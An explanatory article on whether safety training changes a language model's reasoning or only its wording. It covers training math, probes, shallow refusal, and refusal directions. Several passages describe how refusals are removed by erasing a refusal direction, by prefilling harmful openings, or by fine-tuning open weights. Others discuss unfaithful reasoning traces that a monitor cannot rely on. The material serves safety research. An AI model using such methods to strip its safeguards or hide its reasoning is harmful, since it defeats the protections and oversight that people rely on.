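# Does changing what a language model says change how it reasons?

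## What could training change besides the words?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers shape a model's behaviour mostly by showing it answers they want or scoring the answers it gives, then adjusting it to make better answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this training changes the computation that leads to an answer or little more than the final wording. The question matters in practice because developers rely on such training to keep models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

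Take a model that explains, to anyone who asks, how to make a poison gas from household products. Its developer writes several thousand requests of this kind, pairs each with a short refusal, and trains the model until it refuses them all. A user now sees an apology where there used to be instructions. Any of the following may have changed:

- The refusal sentence. The model opens its reply with an apology and otherwise works as before.
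- The written reasoning. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and that working may now mention a safety rule.
- The recognition of harm. The model may have become better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may have separated them all along without acting on the difference.
- The stored knowledge. Some of the chemistry may be gone.
- The ability to reason with that knowledge. The model may still supply each fact and yet fail to combine the facts into a procedure.

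Any combination of these changes is possible, and the apology looks the same in every case. To tell the cases apart, we need to know something about what happens between the request and the reply.

### From text to hidden states and back

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A rare word such as "photoperiodism" may take several tokens (Barez, Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The smaller of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, 24 layers and 20.9 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the stored numbers that determine what each layer does. For every token in the text, the model carries a vector of 2,880 numbers up through the layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state, or activation.

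Each layer adds to that vector twice. Its attention part gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, and its second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the vector at each position separately. With $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

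The final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added, so researchers can try to isolate individual contributions. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the latest position into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Together, these operations make up the model's internal computation. The model computes new hidden states for every text, but its weights change only in training.

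A conversation reaches the model as one string. The code that builds the string, called the chat template, puts marker tokens around each message to show whether it comes from the system (standing instructions), the user or the assistant. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the system message is an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The string ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there, with a refusal or some other reply, until it produces an end marker.

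### Training on text

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

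Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same procedure to chosen replies. For a prompt $x$ and a target reply with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, training reduces this quantity, the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The first token of a refusal adds about 4.6 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 1%, and about 0.1 if the model gives it 90%. A loss mask usually excludes the prompt's tokens, so only the reply's tokens add to the loss directly.

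Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no target text. The model generates several replies, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For qualities that are hard to define, such as helpfulness, the score often comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human comparisons of replies. For mathematics, a short program can score the replies. If the problem is to add the primes below 20, the program extracts the final number and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the working. Lambert writes that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) updates the model per token, while RL from human feedback tunes the response as a whole.

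Training on text updates the weights, which determine how the model computes its hidden states, so it can change the computation as well as the words. In these basic forms, neither the loss nor the reward includes a term for the hidden states, so no one specifies how the computation should change.

Researchers disagree about how much training changes besides the words. The paper *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. Lambert thinks this is wrong as a general account. He grants that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but he holds that RL on checkable problems changes much more than style, because it can teach a model to write out long chains of working and then do better on a range of reasoning tasks.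 The hypothesis suggests that the poison-gas model's knowledge of chemistry is unchanged since pretraining and only the form of its reply is new. Even if that is right, something inside the model must link refusal to harmful requests in particular, or it would also refuse harmless ones, such as requests for cake recipes.

### Output, written reasoning and internal computation

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, describe the usual layout as the user's prompt, then a chain of thought between two special markers, then the response. The gpt-oss models use named channels instead, "analysis" for the working and "final" for the answer. The model generates the working and the answer in the same way, token by token.

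Training can change three things separately. The output is the text a user receives, which may be an answer, a refusal, or a single decision token. The written reasoning, or trace, is the text the model generates before the output. The internal computation is the processing of hidden states that produces every token of both, whether or not the text describes that processing.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the trace as working memory rather than a transcript of the computation. Information moves only upward through the layers, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token, which the model takes in on its next pass. A sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to run through the text at some point, though a short one can stay in the hidden states. Korbak and colleagues also stress that traces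 are incomplete, so a trace can help produce an answer and still omit much of what went into it. Researchers try to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects the computation behind the answer.

Training can also leave out the reasoning trace altogether. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) fine-tunes gpt-oss this way. The procedure appends the header that opens the model's final channel, so the model writes no trace, and it computes the loss on the answer token alone. This leaves open what the trace would look like if the model later wrote one.

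### Knowledge and the disposition to use it

A model may be able to do something and not do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours. Knowing how to make the gas is a capability, while refusing to explain it is a propensity. Evaluations easily confuse the two, because a model that refuses every question in a chemistry exam scores zero, and so might one that never learned any chemistry. After outside experts reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss for dangerous skills, the company separated refusals from other failures.

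Training can also remove knowledge by degrees. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, distinguishes three levels. In behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompts, though the knowledge may persist in its weights. At the next level, training has weakened the knowledge inside the model, but an attacker may still recover part of it. In true forgetting, the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the material. True forgetting is hard to verify because a strict check would require training that second model.

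Developers can try to keep a model from learning harmful knowledge by removing it from the pretraining data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls this approach promising but warns that developers can't easily be sure they have caught every instance in such large datasets. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and later trained the models to refuse. When such a model gives no help with a pathogen, an outsider can't easily tell whether the filtering or the refusal training was responsible.

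### Reading a hidden state with a probe

To examine more than the text, researchers often start with a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden states. For the poison-gas model, a researcher might record the hidden state $h$ at layer 12 for each of a thousand harmful and a thousand harmless requests, then fit a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the harmful requests and negative for the harmless ones. If the probe then sorts new requests correctly, harmfulness is decodable at that layer.

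Information that a probe can decode may have no effect on the reply. Barez and colleagues note that it can be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the property. If most of the harmful requests mention poison, a probe that detects only that word will seem to detect harm. A very flexible probe can score well on almost any set of labels, so careful researchers also fit it to random labels and compare the two accuracies. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the network may hold the information in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses.

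Showing that the model uses the information takes an intervention. One method erases the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

lets the remaining layers run on the edited state, and checks whether the reply changes. Another, activation patching, copies that part from a harmful request into the run on a harmless one and checks whether a refusal appears. There are theoretical grounds for the extra step. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains how a probe can decode a quantity accurately and still point in a direction that fails when someone intervenes along it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, likewise conclude from work on a truthfulness probe that its weights alone do not identify the features a model uses.

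### Four tests

"Training reached the reasoning" is a loose phrase until something could count against it. Four tests tie it down.

1. Is the change visible in hidden states? Researchers run the same prompts through the model before and after training and compare the states, or what probes recover from them. This is a low bar. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last hidden state, so almost any new wording will leave a mark there. A change in the middle layers, while the model is still processing the request, counts for more.

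2. Does intervening on those states change behaviour? Erasing the altered part should bring the old answer back, and an edit of the same size in a random direction should not. The text must also stay coherent, a condition that Tiwari and colleagues impose, because a damaged model may stop refusing for no interesting reason. A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one, since a second route through the network may carry the same information.

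3. Does the change carry over to new tasks and to other modes of answering? For a refusal, that means other dangerous topics, other languages, code in place of prose, a multiple-choice question in place of an open one, and answers with and without a trace.

4. Does the change survive further training? Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and OpenAI warns that attackers could fine-tune the gpt-oss models to get past their refusals. If a little fine-tuning brings back detailed instructions that the new examples never contained, the knowledge was probably there all along. Failing this test does not show that the change was only verbal. It may have been real and easy to reverse.

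Training can strengthen a model's internal representation of harm without making its refusals depend on that representation. Suppose a model's hidden state at the end of a request has just two numbers. The first tracks how harmful the request is, and the second is 1 if the request contains the word "poison" and 0 if it does not. Before training, harmful requests score 0.1 on the first number, harmless ones score 0, and the model answers everything. The developer then trains it to refuse a set of requests, nearly all of which contain "poison". Afterwards, harmful requests score 1 on the first number, but a later layer produces a refusal whenever the second number is above 0.5.

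A probe on the first number now separates harmful from harmless requests by a much wider margin, so the model passes the first test. It fails the second, because it still refuses when a researcher sets that number to zero, changing the state from (1, 1) to (0, 1). It also fails the third, because a request about a "toxin" produces the state (1, 0) and the model gives the instructions. If the researcher had used only the probe, they would have reported that the model refuses because it recognises harm. The model does register harm more strongly than before, but its refusal depends on the second number, and setting that number to zero would stop it from refusing.

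Another version of this model is the same except that its later layer responds to the first number. It passes the first two tests and also refuses the "toxin" request. A customer then fine-tunes it on a few hundred harmless questions with helpful answers. This happens to weaken the link between that number and the refusal, so the model answers everything again. It fails the fourth test, although a probe would still find that the number is 1 for harmful requests.

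## How does training on some tokens affect the rest of the network?

In the last example, the customer trained the model only on harmless questions, and it stopped refusing harmful requests. This can happen because the model processes every token of every text with the same weights, so an update that makes one token more likely also changes the computation for other tokens. How much that computation changes depends on how the training signal travels from the scored tokens back into the network.

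### The loss mask

Suppose a developer has a set of questions, each with a chain of reasoning and a final answer, and wants to train on the answers alone. A loss mask gives each token $y_i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it doesn't:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The reasoning tokens stay in the text, and the model still processes them before it answers, but they don't contribute to the loss.

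To update the weights, the training software computes the gradient of the loss, which measures, for each number in the network, how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly. It starts from the logits, the model's scores for the next token, and works backwards through the layers. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For this loss, the gradient on each logit is the token's predicted probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token (Ren and Sutherland, 2024, *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*).

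Suppose a model is trained on the question "What is 17 × 24?" and the answer, 408, is a single token. If the model gives 408 a probability of 0.2, the gradient of the loss on its logit is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.5 has a gradient of +0.5, and the gradients on the remaining tokens add up to +0.3. The update raises the logit of 408 and lowers the others, and it lowers the most likely wrong answer the most. At a masked position, the gradient on every logit is zero, whatever the model predicts there.

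### How the loss reaches masked reasoning

The answer's loss does depend on the reasoning's hidden states below those logits, because the model attends to the reasoning when it predicts the answer. The loss therefore has a gradient with respect to those hidden states.

A toy model with one number per hidden state makes this concrete. Let a reasoning token's hidden state be $h = vx$, where $x = 2$ is the input and $v = 0.5$ is a weight, so that $h = 1$. The answer position puts a quarter of its attention on this token and adds the result to the logit of 408. Working backwards from the −0.8 above, and counting only the path through this token:

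$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = -0.8 \times 0.25 = -0.2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = -0.2 \times 2 = -0.4$$

A step of size 0.1 raises $v$ to 0.54 and $h$ to 1.08, so the reasoning token's hidden state changes even though the mask covered that token. If the model also uses $h$ to predict the next word of the reasoning, that prediction shifts too, although nobody trained it. Since $v$ is the same weight at every position of every text, all the other hidden states also grow by 8%.

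The last layer's output at a masked position gets no gradient, because the model uses it only for that position's prediction, which the loss excludes. Any gradient from the answer must therefore reach that position lower in the network. The last layer's weights still change, because the answer position uses them too.

The signal thus affects reasoning by two routes, attention and shared weights. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, pull them apart by pretending that each position has its own copy of the weights. With $\theta_i$ for the copy at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$, the full gradient is

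$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_j \sum_{i \le j} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $i < j$ carry the loss at a later token back to the processing of an earlier one. With an answer-only mask, reasoning positions contribute only these terms.

Wu and colleagues tested whether such terms matter by training models with and without them. In one experiment, they used an artificial task in which it helps to compute a value at one position that only later positions need. In one version of the task, ordinary training reduced the error to 0.016. Without the backward terms, the error stayed at 0.97, not far below the 1.26 that a model scores by always answering zero. On ordinary English text, the difference was small for GPT-2, an early language model, whose loss was 3.28 with the terms and 3.40 without. The difference became more noticeable in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. So the loss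 at later positions can train a model to do useful computation at earlier ones, though small models seem to need little of this for ordinary prose. These models were trained on every token, so the figures may not carry over to answer-only training.

Ren and Sutherland analyse the effect of shared weights. For a small step of size $\eta$ on an example $u$, the change in the model's log-probabilities on another example $o$ is roughly

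$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\, A(o)\, K(o,u)\, G(u)$$

Here $G$ is the vector of predictions minus targets, $K$ measures how far the two examples depend on the same weights in the same way, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. When the researchers trained a small network on an image of a handwritten 4, it also gave "4" a higher probability for similar-looking images of other digits. Its predictions for images that looked different hardly changed. The researchers suggest that something similar explains some false statements by fine-tuned language models, which may answer one question with facts from the training answer to another. For the customer's model, the question is therefore how large $K$ is between harmless and harmful requests, which depends on how much they overlap in the weights they use.

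### Answer-only training in EKLAV

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EKLAV*, trained a smaller "student" model on answers alone while keeping the reasoning in the training text. A large "teacher" model had written the reasoning traces, which judged whether a passage was relevant to a search query or ranked tables by relevance to a question. The usual method trains the student to reproduce both the trace and the answer, but EKLAV computes the loss only on the answer. For passages, roughly the first half of the trace goes into the prompt as a hint, without any sentences that give away the verdict, and the rest stays in the reply but is excluded from the loss. At test time the student sees none of the teacher's text and writes its own trace.

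In an appendix, Singh and colleagues make the argument about attention given above and note its limits. Because the teacher's tokens are fixed text, the gradient adjusts how the student processes them but does not pass through any choice of words by the student. A nonzero gradient also does not establish that the student's later answers will depend on its own traces, or that those traces will be faithful. The student could even do well in training by copying the verdict, which the masked half of the trace often contains. One sign of copying is that when one student began its second pass through the data, its training loss fell roughly tenfold, while its loss on held-out examples barely moved.

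The students' traces did differ. On 899 query-passage pairs, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 198 words per trace after EKLAV, compared with 312 after the usual method. It typically gave its first verdict 85% of the way through instead of 37%, and it reversed a verdict in 5% of traces instead of 16%. But this compares two trained models, and the usual method explicitly teaches the student to write like the teacher.

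Singh and colleagues also trained a student on table rankings with no reasoning in the training text, then measured how far each student's word choice had drifted from the original model's, on a scale where 0 means identical. The student trained without reasoning scored 0.373, against 0.252 for the usual method and 0.232 for EKLAV. Since its training text had no reasoning for attention to act on, the drift in its written reasoning must have come through the shared weights. Word choice is weak evidence about the underlying computation, but the result shows that training on bare answers can change what a model writes before the answer.

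The change does not always improve performance. EKLAV raised Qwen3-8B's average score on passage ranking from 31.5 to 34.2. When Singh and colleagues masked the whole trace and left out the hint, the score was 30.3, so the mask alone did not produce the gain. In exploratory runs on mathematics, EKLAV lowered accuracy in 23 of 29 comparisons, by 5.9 percentage points on average. Gradients flow into masked text in the same way in all of these cases, so no one could have predicted from gradient flow alone which of them would improve performance.

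### Rewarding only the answer

In supervised fine-tuning the text is given. In reinforcement learning the model writes the trace $c$ and the answer $a$ itself. For a question $x$ and a reward $R$ on the answer alone, the expected reward is

$$J = \sum_{c,a} p(c \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, c)\, R(a)$$

Training needs the gradient of $J$, and only the two probabilities depend on the weights. For any probability, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and the log of a product is a sum of logs. So:

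$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\,\big(\nabla \log p(c \mid x) + \nabla \log p(a \mid x, c)\big)\big]$$

The reward on the answer also multiplies the gradient for the reasoning trace. If the answer earns 1, the update raises the probability of the sampled trace, much as fine-tuning on that trace would. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes $\log p(c \mid x)$ as a sum over the trace's tokens, which shows that each token gets its own direct gradient. If a loss mask excludes the reasoning tokens, they get only an indirect gradient.

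Reinforcement learning and training with a loss mask are otherwise similar. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) points out that, for one small step, the update from a fine-tuning objective is generally a weighted sum of the gradients of token log-probabilities. A loss mask sets the weights to 0 or 1, and reinforcement learning sets them by reward.

In practice, developers subtract a baseline $b$, usually close to the average reward, from the reward and use the difference $R - b$, called the advantage. Training then makes the trace behind a below-average answer less likely. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, go through the proof that the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the expected value of $\nabla \log p$ is zero, and so is $b$ times that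 value. They also stress the weakness that every token in a sample gets the same advantage, so the update treats the decisive step of a calculation the same as the preamble before it.

Developers can leave the reasoning trace's term out of the training objective. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained a model that produces meaningless filler tokens before its answer, and applied the advantage only to the answer tokens. They note that training still shapes the filler indirectly, through the hidden states that the answer draws on.

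Training can also put too much weight on the answer relative to the trace. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discusses two methods that raise the probability of the correct answer with the same weight after any trace, good or bad. If a trace concludes that 7 apples remain and the correct answer is 6, these methods still train the model to answer 6. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this promotes poor reasoning, because it rewards a mismatch between trace and answer. Their own method scales the update by the model's probability of giving the correct answer after that trace, so a trace that leads to 7 has little effect.

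### An arithmetic example

In the 17 × 24 example, suppose the model has two ways of answering. With method A, it writes out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, adds them, and is right 90% of the time. With method B, it writes down a product straight away and is right 30% of the time. At the start it picks each method with probability 0.5, so we can set both logits to 0, and the mean reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

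For a softmax choice, the gradient of the mean reward on a method's logit is the method's probability times the gap between its own success rate and the mean:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_A} = 0.5\,(0.9 - 0.6) = +0.15, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_B} = 0.5\,(0.3 - 0.6) = -0.15$$

Training now follows the gradient upward to increase the reward. One step of size 1 moves the logits to 0.15 and −0.15, and the probability of method A becomes $1/(1 + e^{-0.3})$, or about 57%. The mean reward rises to about 0.645. After ten such steps the model picks method A about 89% of the time.

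The scoring program had no information about which method the model used. With a baseline of 0.6, any wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6 and any correct one has +0.4, whether it came from a lucky guess with method B or a careful calculation with method A. Training makes method B less likely only because it fails more often. Its average advantage is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.3, while method A's is +0.3. The reward favours traces that tend to come before correct answers. The trace would still have received an advantage of +0.4 if the model had worked out 408 in its hidden states before writing anything and the partial products had played no part in the calculation.

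### When every sample earns the same reward

The most common way to get a baseline for reasoning models is to compare samples with one another. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same prompt $G$ times, and sample $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

With six correct answers out of eight, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. With eight out of eight, every reward equals the mean, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, so the reward has no effect on the update. The same happens when all eight are wrong.

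This matters for the reasoning because the eight traces may be completely different. Suppose the poison-gas model earns 1 for refusing and 0 for helping, and it already refuses all eight times. In one trace the model identifies the danger in the request, and in another it rambles before reaching the same apology. GRPO can't reinforce the better trace over the other on this prompt, because all eight outputs score the same.

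Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are common when a question is very easy or very hard for the model. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the group size. For groups of eight, that is under 2% when $p = 0.6$, 66% when $p = 0.95$, and 92% when $p = 0.01$. *TSPO* (2026) tracked a model as it learned to answer questions by searching, in groups of five, and found that at least 40% of groups were entirely wrong throughout training.

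### Limits on how far the model moves

Developers often add a penalty to the training objective to keep the model close to the one they started with. The objective becomes $J - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's current token probabilities are from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *SVoT* (2026) gives the full GRPO objective, which also clips the update to remove the incentive for moving a token's probability too far in one round.

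In the arithmetic example, the penalty stops training when the log-odds of method A equal $0.6/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.6$, the model ends up using method A 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, nearly always. The penalty also acts on prompts where the reward has no effect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that the KL penalty dominated the updates when training used 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts.

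The penalty constrains the network less than it may seem to, because it compares token probabilities. The hidden states can change as long as roughly the same words come out. Some developers also train without the penalty, as Zhou and colleagues did.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the weights themselves. The developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose scaled product gets added to it:

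$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. Singh and colleagues used $r = 32$ and $\alpha = 64$. For a 2,880 by 2,880 matrix, a rank of 32 means training 184,320 numbers, which is 2.2% of the about 8.3 million in the full matrix.

A low-rank update limits how many independent directions a matrix's output can change in, but not how far it can move along each one. Even a rank-1 update, which changes the output along a single direction, could create or remove the link between the harm number and the refusal in the two-number model at the end of the last section. Every token also passes through the altered matrices, so masked reasoning is no safer from a low-rank update than from a full one.

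Training on answers can therefore change the weights a model reasons with, but this does not show that the model starts reasoning in a new way. In the arithmetic example, the model went from using the better method half the time to 57% of the time, without improving at either method. A real update could do the same. It could also make the model more accurate within a method, or strengthen a shortcut in the hidden states that never appears in the trace. Each of these changes raises the reward, and no term in the gradient formula distinguishes between them.

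## What changes inside a model that learns to refuse?

Researchers can't tell from gradients alone which change a model makes when it learns to refuse, so they compare chat models with the base models they came from, which have had only pretraining. The best-known comparisons, from 2023 and 2024, are the main evidence for the view that safety training is shallow. They cover models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2.

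### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from another model, then measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models' next-token predictions at every position in each answer. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the rest of it much as the base model did.

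The opening words of a reply largely determine what follows. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model answered 68.6% of them harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers started the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that people who open with a refusal rarely go on to help, so safety training only had to make that opening likely. Likewise, when a reply began with harmful text, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

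Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example replies don't write half a set of instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful openings left to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a theorem that the gradients of standard safety training concentrate on the early tokens of a reply. Suppose, for example, that a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 1% and, once the refusal has begun, gives each later token 95%. By the formula from the last section, the gradient on the correct token's logit is −0.99 at the first position and only −0.05 at the later ones.

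Other training methods affect more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a staged curriculum. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout replies to safety-related prompts and low on general ones. But *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety training of current models as shallow, so these methods may not be the norm.

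"A few tokens deep" refers to positions in the response, though, not layers in the model. Qi and colleagues compared predictions, and a model predicts even the first token only after processing the request through all its layers. Training could have altered that processing at any layer.

A model's hidden states can still carry information about harm late in a reply, even where its predictions are unchanged. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of replies and probed the hidden states at those tokens. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart as they went on, yet the models were not using this information to stop. The hidden states of the replies' own tokens gave a much weaker signal.

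### A direction for refusal

In 2024 researchers also looked for refusal in the hidden states themselves. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's hidden states over a set of harmful instructions $H$, did the same for a set of harmless ones $S$, and subtracted:

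$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x)$$

Features that vary between requests, such as length, tend to average out if the two sets are similar in that respect. This leaves a direction along which the sets differ on average.

Erasing the component along $r$ largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding $r$ made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for three health benefits of yoga with $r$ added, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Erasing the component had little effect on most other abilities. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on a broad knowledge test and from 91.2 to 90.8 on school mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell more consistently.

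This is good evidence on the second of the four tests, since editing the hidden states both induced and suppressed refusal. It is weaker evidence about what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and warn that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

The two-number model from the first section shows why the intervention can't settle this. The first number measures harm, and the second is 1 if the request contains the word "poison". Suppose the two numbers average 1 and 0.6 for harmful requests, and 0 and 0.1 for harmless ones. The difference in means is (1, 0.5), which mixes harm with "poison". A harmful request containing "poison" has the state (1, 1), and erasing that direction from it leaves (−0.2, 0.4). Both numbers are now below the threshold of 0.5, so the refusal disappears whichever number the later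 layer responds to.

### More than one direction

Later work found that the difference in means also captures features unrelated to refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal with few side effects. Erasing these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less, on average, than erasing the difference in means. Some of the damage from erasing the difference in means therefore came from parts of it that refusal did not need.

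They also found whole regions of directions that control refusal. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions where any positive combination controlled refusal, though less reliably as the number of directions grew. Perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms, because later layers mix them. Erasing one leaves the others untouched at that point in the network, but the researchers saw one direction weaken in later layers after they had erased another. They therefore searched for directions that stay unchanged at every layer when another is erased, and still found several. Each additional one had less effect on refusal, but erasing several together had more effect than erasing one. A weakness of the study is that the researchers found all the directions by optimising towards the same target replies, which they had generated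 with the original averaged direction.

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, questions with missing information and questions that treat the model as a person. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them made three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals. One produced remarks about not being human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

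Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few active features from a large dictionary. The different kinds of refusal shared a small core of features, but each kind also had many of its own. Consistent with this, erasing the safety direction left roughly 30% to 50% of refusals in place for requests unrelated to safety. The finding that every direction acts as the same control deserves more caution, because at the strengths the researchers report, the models refused nearly all harmless requests, which is far from normal operation.

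One direction may not account for every refusal, even for harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the erasure experiment, and the refusal rate fell from 68% to 20%. The model also wrongly refused some harmless requests. Their hidden states lay among those for requests it answered, so the direction that marks harmful requests did not distinguish the two groups.

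There is also evidence that refusal depends on only a small part of what a model represents about a request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) copied larger and larger parts of the representation of moral content between runs of OLMo, an open model. The model's moral judgements shifted more with each added part, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single dimension, which tracked harm. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also reports that harm and refusal have partly separate signals.

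### What carries over from the base model

These experiments don't show which parts existed before safety training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with models that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with the Instruct models that companies release for chat, which had been through every stage of training. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

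To find where the models store facts, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the hidden state from the true statement into the run on the false one, at one layer and token at a time, and mapped how far each change moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". On seven datasets, the maps for Llama's base and Instruct models had correlations of 0.98 or more. However, the researchers set the lower half of the range to zero, so the maps would not show small shifts.

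Hidden states copied from the base model into the trained models almost always worked, but those copied the other way often failed. Training had kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones.

The direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones hardly changed with training. A probe fitted to the base model classified statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy in the Instruct model, compared with 94.7% for a probe fitted to the Instruct model itself. The two probes' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other on all six datasets. Adding the base model's direction to the trained models' hidden states also flipped their true-or-false answers about as well as adding their own directions did.

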